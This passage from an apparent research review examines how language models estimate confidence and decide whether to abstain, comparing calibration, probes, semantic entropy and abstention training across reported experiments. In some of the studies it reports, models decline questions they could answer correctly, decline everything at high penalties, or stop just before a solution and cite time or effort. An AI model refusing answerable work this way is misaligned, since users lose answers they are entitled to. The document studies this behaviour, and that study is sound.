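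The five terms are more useful as a checklist of what can contribute to the gap than as a way to divide it into separate parts. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger model often improves both its answers and their ranking. The formal bound can also fail. It covers questions whose label is 0 or 1, and its approximation term is zero whenever the model answers 1, even if the true label is nearly always 0. Measuring the model against the best possible answer repairs this, but the first two terms then add up to the error rate among released answers. That rate is already at least as large as the gap, so the repaired bound can't be used to determine how much of the gap comes from ranking.

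Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and compared four ways of scoring the predictions. The first, *softmax*, uses the network's raw top probability, and the second applies temperature scaling to it. The third, *self-adaptive training*, revises uncertain training labels as the network learns and adds an option to abstain. The fourth, a *deep ensemble*, averages five networks trained from different starting points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the full results, with the gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

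| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

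Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but reduced its gap by only 0.001. The ensemble had more than twice the ECE of the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was almost a quarter smaller.

Softmax and temperature scaling can be compared directly because they score the same predictions, but the other two methods also change the predictions. Galil and colleagues warn that this kind of average gap is sensitive to overall accuracy, so the smaller gaps of those two methods may not come from better ranking alone. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that methods with a built-in option to abstain perform well because their classifier is better, not because of how they select predictions. In a smaller test on Google's language model Gemma 3, Rabanser and Papernot again found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE without narrowing the gap,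 while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

They also tried to predict each network's errors from its internal features, using a small loss predictor trained on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, the loss predictor's advantage over the network's own confidence grew during training for the softmax and temperature-scaled scores, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On a harder task, recognising car models, the advantage stayed small only for the ensembles. The plots show only the change in advantage since the first round of training, so they do not show how much ranking ability each score lacked at the start.

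Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage, where the advantage is how much a loss predictor reduces squared error when predicting the model's mistakes. This bound fails at low coverage. Suppose a model is always right on 1% of questions and right half the time on the rest, with the same confidence throughout. The best loss predictor has an advantage of about 0.0025, so the bound is about 0.07. At 1% coverage, however, the best ordering is 100% accurate and a random choice is 50.5% accurate, so the ranking error is nearly 0.5. The proof omits a division by the coverage c. With the best possible loss predictor, the ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage / c), so even a small advantage can allow a large ranking error when a system answers few questions.

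Ranking can also deteriorate when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and digital noise. The average gap was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the highest severity. On tissue slides examined for cancer, the curve fell further below the ideal when the slides came from a hospital system absent from the training data. The classifier probably also made more errors on the corrupted images, so worse ranking may not account for the whole increase. But no order-preserving map could have removed the part due to ranking, even if it were fitted to labels from the new images.

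### When a score is fitted and whether it reorders answers

The experiments partly support the common view that correcting a model's confidence scores after training changes only their values, while training is the way to make them rank answers better.

| | Order kept, or nearly so | Order changed |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Platt scaling; isotonic regression, apart from ties | a probe; a separate map for each type of question |
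| During training | focal loss on CIFAR-10 | label smoothing; RLCR |

Like Platt scaling, a probe leaves the model unchanged, but it can give different probabilities to two answers with the same raw score. Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers also reordered the answers of an already trained model.

Training can correct a model's confidence values while barely improving how they rank its answers. This happened when Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence.

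Comparing trained confidence only with a Platt-scaled or temperature-scaled score therefore cannot show that training was necessary. The experiment also has to include a probe or another score fitted afterwards that can reorder the answers.

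## Does abstention training teach a model to spot its errors or to answer better?

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors because it declines questions it would have got wrong, or because it has learned to answer more questions correctly. After TruthRL training, Llama 3.1 8B declined more questions but also gave more correct answers. A lower error rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to recognise its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured the two effects separately, then tested whether ordinary accuracy training followed by selective answering would do as well.

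### Scores that mix accuracy with refusals

Researchers who train models to abstain usually report only one of accuracy, the *hallucination rate* (the share of questions answered wrongly), or the difference between the two. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, the hallucination rate counts it as a correct answer, and the difference counts it as halfway between an error and a correct answer.

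Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% versus 8%) but also lower accuracy (4.95% versus 72%). Neither measure shows which model abstains better, because the bolder one might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

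Even random refusals lower the hallucination rate. A model that is wrong on 40% of questions and withholds half its answers at random has a hallucination rate of 20% across all questions, but 40% of the answers it gives are still wrong. Accuracy on answered questions avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how many questions the model declined. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold for selective answering so that it answers the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model.

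### An exact split of the risk

Suppose a starting model gets a share r₀ of the questions wrong. After training, or with a filter added, the system answers a share c of the questions. Its remaining errors are the original errors, minus the net number it has corrected, minus the original errors it now withholds. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

risk = r₀/c − answering ability − [(1 − c)/c] × distinguishing ability

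*Answering ability* is the number of wrong answers that training corrects, minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, as a share of the answers given. *Distinguishing ability* is the share of the questions the trained model declines to answer that the starting model got wrong.

Take a model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A filter withholds 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong, so its distinguishing ability is 80%. The risk is

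400/700 − 240/700 = 160/700 = 22.9%

Now suppose a trained model declines the same 300 questions, but has also corrected 50 of the other answers and spoiled 15. The net gain of 35 gives it an answering ability of 5%, and the risk falls to

400/700 − 35/700 − 240/700 = 125/700 = 17.9%

The trained model has the lower risk, though it is no better at choosing what to decline.

The factor (1 − c)/c determines how much distinguishing ability affects risk. Each percentage point of distinguishing ability lowers risk by 0.43 points in this example, 4 points at 20% coverage, and only 0.11 points at 90% coverage.

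The split is exact, but it scores every refusal against the starting model's answer. If the starting model got a question wrong and training then taught it the answer, a refusal still counts as good. Distinguishing ability can therefore overstate how well a trained model spots its own errors.

### TruthRL against selective answering

Zhang and colleagues used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. They trained and tested each one separately on three sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, without letting it look anything up.

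One of their scores for selective answering was semantic entropy, computed from ten extra answers to each question. The score groups answers with the same meaning. If the groups hold shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of six, three and one gives 0.90, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. The system withholds answers to the questions with the highest entropy.

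The table gives distinguishing ability at TruthRL's coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The first row follows from the starting models' average error rate.

| Method | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|
| Withholding at random | about 55% |
| Token probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
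| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy matched TruthRL without any training. TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about its own errors when it is compared with token probability, but token probability was barely better than chance here.

TruthRL still had the lower mean risk, at 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. Its answering ability was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.1%, which more than accounts for the difference. Semantic entropy had the lower risk in only one setting, Qwen3-8B on PopQA, at 28.5% compared with 31.5%. TruthRL's answering ability was only 1.2% there, and at 20% coverage semantic entropy's one-point lead in distinguishing ability lowered its risk by about 4 points. The overall pattern matches what *Towards Better Selective Classification* found for image classifiers.

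### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues' method, *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select* (TAPS), has two stages. In the first, reinforcement learning gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so the model never gains by declining. In the second, an external score determines which answers to release. The most reliable score came from a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its response. The researchers fitted the probe to the model's new activations after the accuracy training.

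TAPS was compared with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO using the same starting models and training questions. Each row shows mean risk at the coverage of the method named on the left. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
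| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 27.27% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

TAPS with a probe had a risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. On these questions, R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than using a probe to filter the starting model's answers.

TAPS's mean risk was only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and that advantage came from one model. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine with Qwen3-8B, where the mean difference was 5.05 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, it had the lower risk in only 8 of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because each of the nine settings appears three times, usually at nearly the same coverage. The results show that training the two skills separately can work about as well as TruthRL,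 but not that it is generally better.

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points across settings and lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage. But it sometimes made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama, while the refitted probe was steadier. At UCPO's coverage, mean risk with semantic entropy rose from 24.6% before accuracy training to 25.5% after it.

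Zhang and colleagues also added a probe to TruthRL, using Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination's risk-coverage curve largely overlapped with that of TAPS. On the other two datasets, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, so TruthRL's refusals may contribute something that a probe misses. However, the combination can only withhold more answers. It cannot provide answers to questions that TruthRL has already declined.

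These findings cover small models and short factual answers. The researchers leave larger models, agents and questions with retrieved documents for later work. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it marked a correct answer wrong, so the reported risks are probably somewhat too high.

### A better score or better numbers?

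Terven and colleagues treated learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate steps. Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question once, and every filter judged those same answers. The original score was P(True).

To learn a better score, they trained a small set of additional parameters to predict correctness from the question and the answer, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. A control used the same 8,000 labels only to refit the original score. The results below are averaged over the thresholds 0.65 and 0.85, except for risk, which is computed on the released answers pooled across the two thresholds. The payoff is 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error, which is Chow's rule scaled down.

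| Filter | AUROC | Brier score | Coverage | Risk | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.779 | 0.314 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Original score, calibrated | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Original score, refitted with 8,000 labels and calibrated | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.1% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned score, calibrated | 0.852 | 0.154 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Calibration turned a loss into a small gain by making the threshold stricter in practice. With the same score, the extra labels didn't help. The learned score ranked the answers better, so the system could release more of them with fewer errors. At t = 0.65, the two calibrated filters each released about 40% of the answers, and the learned score lowered the risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. Since the answers were identical, all the improvement came from separating right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

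The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B itself to answer or decline, using four versions of the reward and training procedure with three runs each. The best version had a mean payoff of +0.009, lower than that of the calibrated original score. Results varied too much between runs to show which changes helped. These runs used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the learned score, so they are not a fair test of abstention training.

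One obstacle they identified is that a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally if none of the sampled responses to a question abstains. Comparing the responses then gives the model no signal that errors now carry a larger penalty.

### One model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a clear advantage for directly training the decision whether to answer. Its method, *reinforced hesitation*, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, called specialists, each with a different λ, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For comparison, they trained another copy with RLCR and withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

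| Penalty λ | Threshold | RLCR coverage | Specialist coverage | RLCR risk | Specialist risk | Specialist's lead in points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 11.3% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 94% | 7.8% | 6.7% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 87% | 92% | 6.7% | 6.6% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87% | 87% | 6.7% | 6.0% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 45% | 66% | 5.7% | 4.2% | +18.6 |

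At the highest penalty, the specialist answered many more questions than RLCR and still had a lower risk.

The experiment did not hold answering ability fixed, because every specialist is a different model, but other figures suggest that better answers explain little of the result. Without a penalty, the two approaches were almost equally accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues checked how well the model trained without a penalty did on the problems each specialist usually declined. If that model answered everything except the problems that the λ = 10 specialist declined, about 4.5% of its answers would be wrong, close to the specialist's 4.2%. The specialist's low risk therefore comes almost entirely from its choice of problems to decline, whereas TruthRL's lead over semantic entropy came from better answers.

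However, the external score was weak. RLCR's results at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 are nearly identical, so the model rarely stated a confidence between them. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 cut coverage from 87% to 45%. If the researchers had kept the threshold at 0.83 for the penalty of 10, RLCR would have earned 22.9 points per 100 questions instead of 16.7, reducing the specialist's lead by a third. A developer with labelled examples could have found this better threshold.

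At a penalty of 5, where coverage was almost equal, the specialist's risk was 6.0% and RLCR's was 6.7%. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that a specialist can beat a threshold on raw stated confidence, but they didn't compare the specialists with any other confidence score. A probe or semantic entropy might have come closer to the specialists than stated confidence did at higher penalties, so it is still unclear whether a specialist can beat the stronger scores that matched TruthRL.

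They accept that the two approaches would make the same decisions if the answers were the same and the confidence perfectly calibrated. But they argue that the approaches can differ when training is limited, because a specialist has to learn only whether to answer at one penalty, while RLCR has to learn a probability that works at all of them. On problems that need long reasoning, the model may also have to decide whether to keep searching before it has an answer to score. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, the specialist for λ = 10 sometimes followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised model but stopped just before the solution. In a sample of 44 refusals, 59% cited time or effort.

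This approach requires a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to replace the MATH specialists with one model given the penalty in its prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the specialists. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests *threshold-conditioned tuning*, which also aims to make one model follow a stated threshold. Some specialists also became useless at high penalties. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 20 declined everything. On medical questions, the one trained with λ = 10 declined more than 99%, although no medical specialist reached the 91% accuracy that this penalty requires.

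Che and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. When they trained the model to report confidence and applied the threshold afterwards, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. When they instead trained it on the same mixture of questions to abstain, it almost stopped answering.

Question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Answering everything lost points on the mixture Che and colleagues built, whereas on MATH, a model that is right 88% of the time still gains points by answering everything at a penalty of 5. At a penalty of 10 it loses points, and the specialist for that penalty went through an unstable period of frequent refusals before settling.

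## Does a model's confidence drive its decision to abstain?

A model with no abstention training will still decline some questions if the prompt lets it. If its confidence drives those refusals, correcting the confidence might also improve which questions it declines. If not, developers have to fix confidence and abstention separately.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. They used a two-stage picture from research on human and animal decisions. In the first stage, the model forms a confidence C in its answer. In the second, a decision rule compares C with a threshold T:

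probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − C)/τ))

When C equals T, the model abstains half the time. A larger τ makes the change around T more gradual, and as τ approaches 0, the formula becomes a strict cut-off, as in Chow's rule. With T = 0.77 and τ = 0.20, a model abstains on 79% of questions where its confidence is 0.5 and on 34% where its confidence is 0.9.

### Confidence measured before the model can abstain

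Kumaran and colleagues gave the questions in SimpleQA four answer options each. In the first phase, the model had to pick one. They measured its confidence from token probabilities and corrected it by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. The model could not yet abstain, so the option to do so could not have influenced this score.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, to the same 1,000 questions. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. The table shows the results. Accuracy on the answered questions is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

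| Model | Accuracy, no abstaining | Abstained when allowed | Accuracy of released answers | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The implicit threshold is the first-phase confidence at which a fitted curve gives a 50% chance of abstaining. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 77% would suit a user who loses about 3.3 points per error, and a threshold of 38% would suit one who loses about 0.6. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain, however, because the coefficients printed for a regression on confidence alone put its threshold at 56%.

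Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia text about it could be found. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor tested.

But the models often declined questions they would have answered correctly. If GPT-4o would have given the same answers as in the first phase, about 40% of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong, compared with 36% if it had declined at random. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its choices did, with an AUROC of 0.75. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external threshold on those scores could have released the same number of answers with about 82% accuracy, compared with the 69% GPT-4o achieved by deciding for itself.

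### Changing the confidence inside the model

The second phase shows a correlation, but a hard question might lower confidence and raise abstention without one causing the other. *Activation steering* tests whether confidence affects abstention. Researchers record a model's activations in two sets of cases, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the activations while the model handles new questions. If the difference represents higher confidence, and confidence drives abstention, adding it should make the model abstain less and subtracting it should make it abstain more.

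Kumaran and colleagues tested whether changing Gemma 3 27B's confidence changes how often it abstains. They compared 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with 25 on which it preferred the answer only slightly. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference would not simply reflect accuracy. They then steered the model on 500 other questions. It abstained on about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

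Steering changed how often the model answered far more than it changed the accuracy of the released answers, which was 59.2% at 33.5% coverage and 53.7% at 93% coverage. Even the most cautious setting removed few errors relative to the number of answers it withheld.

The researchers then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through confidence. They used net confidence, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. Each unit of steering raised net confidence by about 0.11, and each unit of net confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product of these two effects, −0.55, estimates the part of steering's effect that passed through net confidence. The total effect was −0.82, so net confidence accounted for 67% of it.

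A second path, through the decision rule, accounted for 26% of the effect. This path was measured as the change in the chance of abstaining at a given confidence in the best answer. Some direct effect remained. The shares do not add up to 100% because the outcome is modelled on a logistic curve.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when net confidence was negative. Net confidence is therefore almost a restatement of the decision it is meant to explain. The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose its 50 questions partly by the probability of the abstain option. A direction that only encoded "pick option 5" could have produced much the same results.

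### Changing the threshold instead

In the fourth phase, each model was prompted to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that probability exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. If confidence and the decision rule are separate stages, the confidence measured in the first phase should still predict abstention when the threshold changes.

It did so in all four models. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the first-phase confidence had effects of about the same size. Adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised a standard measure of fit from 0.105 to 0.241.

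The models did not apply the stated threshold accurately, though. A model that followed the instruction and was 80% confident would answer until the threshold reached 80%. In the fitted curves, the threshold at which an 80%-confident model was equally likely to answer or abstain was 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o would therefore abstain more often than not at a threshold of 60%, despite being 80% confident. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave by only about 1 point.

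Gemma barely reacted to the first version of the prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually does. Other experiments have found that models respond weakly to stated penalties.

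### Why recalibration leaves the decision alone

Recalibration changes a score outside the model, and the model never receives the result. Kumaran and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's confidence by dividing its logits by 4.1, but GPT-4o would have declined the same questions without this step.

Recalibration can therefore correct a decision to abstain that is made outside the model, but not the model's own refusals. If GPT-4o declines 56.6% of the questions, no later correction can raise coverage above 43.4%.

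Temperature-scaled confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than raw confidence did, with a fit of 0.153 compared with 0.063. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the scaled score better reflects the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that raw scores bunch together near 1, and spreading them out lets a logistic curve fit better. The result held after the researchers standardised both scores, but standardising only shifts and rescales a score, so it does not undo the bunching.

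A corrected confidence can influence the model's decision only if it is fed back into the model. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether models act on such a signal. They let nine open reasoning models work on a question, inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt about the answer into each model's reasoning, and let the model continue. Each model could then answer or call a tool for help, which is similar to abstaining.

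Compared with the confident sentence, the doubtful one raised the rate at which models asked for help by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, meaning that it asked for help with a question it got wrong alone or answered one it got right. This was 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

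Saxena and Upadhyay inserted the same two sentences for every question, regardless of how likely an error was. A model that follows such sentences indiscriminately might do well if a good external score determined which sentence was inserted, because its decisions would then track errors about as well as the score does. Saxena and Upadhyay did not test this.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

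Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probability, although it was a less accurate guide than token probability to whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) then examined what verbal confidence measures.

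In this study, the model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that it will be able to abstain. It then sees its answer again and either commits to it, by showing it to a fictitious user, or abstains. For each confidence score, Kumaran computed one AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct and another for predicting whether the model would abstain. The table gives both for the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with verbal confidence on the ten-step scale.

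| Model | Verbal, correctness | Verbal, abstention | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Verbal confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted the truth, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. For token probability, the average difference over 23 combinations was close to zero, although the differences for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o in the table are sizeable. In reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted the decision better than the truth in 15 of 16 combinations.

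A gap of this kind does not prove that verbal confidence measures something other than correctness. It can also arise when a model has one poor estimate of whether each answer is right and uses it both to report confidence and to decide whether to abstain. Suppose such a model reports high confidence in 500 answers and commits to them, and reports low confidence in another 500 and abstains. If 55% of the first group and 45% of the second are right, its reported confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.55.

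Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probability could predict. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Removing the part of token probability that verbal confidence could predict left a score that predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

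Even if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the leftover part could still predict abstention and not correctness, as Kumaran found. If the model uses the same estimate to decide whether to commit, an estimate that is too high by chance makes it both report more confidence and commit more often. The argument depends on the leftover part predicting neither outcome, which would hold only if the noise didn't also affect the decision. The test shows that the report and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from an error in the model's judgement of itself.

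### Directions inside the model

Kumaran also looked at Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered and before the prompt mentioned abstaining. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) had used steering to study where in the network verbal confidence forms, and Kumaran builds on its evidence that this point helps to produce the confidence the model states. A probe fitted there predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second probe, fitted to predict correctness, reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the question.

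Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two it was −0.01, and Gemma 3 gave similar results. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) likewise reports a cosine similarity below 0.04 between the directions for accuracy and for verbal confidence.

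Two quantities can be related even if their directions are nearly perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and noise in a weak probe also pushes the similarity towards zero. The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. Decisions to abstain were related to correctness, with GPT-4o abstaining on 85% of the SimpleQA questions it had got wrong and 65% of those it had got right.

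Kumaran's steering experiment is more informative because it avoids the circularity of the earlier steering test. It used a direction built from verbal confidence before the model could abstain, with the part shared with token probability removed. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The matching direction for token probability also changed the abstention rate. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two kinds of confidence had nearly the same direction.

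### How both findings can hold

The first study found that confidence drives abstention, and the second found that verbal confidence is a poor guide to correctness. These findings are compatible because confidence can determine whether a model abstains even if it doesn't accurately predict whether the model's answer is correct.

Kumaran proposes that token probability mainly reflects the evidence for the answer, and that after answering, the model uses this evidence to assess itself. This assessment would be tied more closely to whether the model will commit to its answer than to whether the answer is right, and verbal confidence would reflect part of it. The first study had already given some evidence for this. In Gemma 3, a probe for correctness did not help predict abstention once the researchers had accounted for both confidence scores. Other information in the activations did predict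 the coming decision, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the same adjustment. The researchers do not know what this information represents, but correcting either confidence score would not change it.

A change in the decision rule can also make a model abstain much more or less often while its confidence stays the same. In the second study, GPT-4o rated its SimpleQA answers before it saw any instructions about abstaining. It then abstained on 72% of questions when the prompt included a warning to be cautious and on 35% when Kumaran removed the warning.

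Verbal confidence can be defended on the grounds that its poor calibration is easy to repair. Kumaran and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to the ratings of their four models, which lowered the ECE from a range of 0.16 to 0.27 to at most 0.032. The corrected ratings still helped predict abstention in every model, so the map had not erased the information in them.

However, much of that information concerns what the model will do. The ratings had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. Correcting the ratings with an order-preserving map cannot improve their AUROC, and the corrected ratings resemble score A, the constant 0.6. The evidence for the reply is stronger in reasoning models. Verbal confidence ranked answers better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare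 them. For the reasoning version of Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.70 for verbal confidence and 0.54 for token probability.

If a model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain depend on the same internal state, training one may change the other, which recalibration cannot do. This would fit Damani and colleagues' finding that rewarding a model for abstaining also improved how well its stated confidence ranked answers. But training could also make a model report more confidence and answer more readily without making it better at recognising its errors.

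## Do models abstain more when told that errors cost more?

Under Chow's rule, a model should answer fewer questions as the penalty for errors rises, dropping those it is least likely to get right. Researchers can test this by stating the penalty or the threshold t in the prompt. As Terven and colleagues point out, such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

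### What an abstention rate leaves out

A model's abstention rate alone doesn't show whether it declines the right questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with t = 0.75, a model that declines any 500 has an abstention rate of 50%, but its mean payoff depends on which 500 it declines. The payoff is +0.30 if it declines the 500 whose answers score B marks 0.3, −0.30 if it declines 500 at random, and −0.90 if it declines the other 500, which it answers more accurately.

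Checking whether the abstention rate rises with the threshold is also not enough. A model that refuses a random 50% of questions at t = 0.5 and a random 90% at t = 0.9 passes this check, even though its refusals are unrelated to its errors. A model that applies Chow's rule to score B fails the check between t = 0.5 and t = 0.85, because none of its confidence values lies between the two thresholds and it therefore declines the same 500 questions at both.

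*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, by the independent researcher Dongsun Moon, tests three things separately: whether the model treats abstaining as a possible reply, whether it compares the threshold with a probability of being right, and whether its estimate of that probability is accurate.

### One line in the prompt

Moon tested three checkpoints, saved at successive stages of training after pretraining, from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and awards t points for abstaining. In half of the prompts, Moon also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 trivia and factual questions.

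| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

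Raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points to the abstention rates of four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place. The result therefore isn't explained by a 93% abstention rate leaving little room to rise. Other wording changes had larger effects than the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

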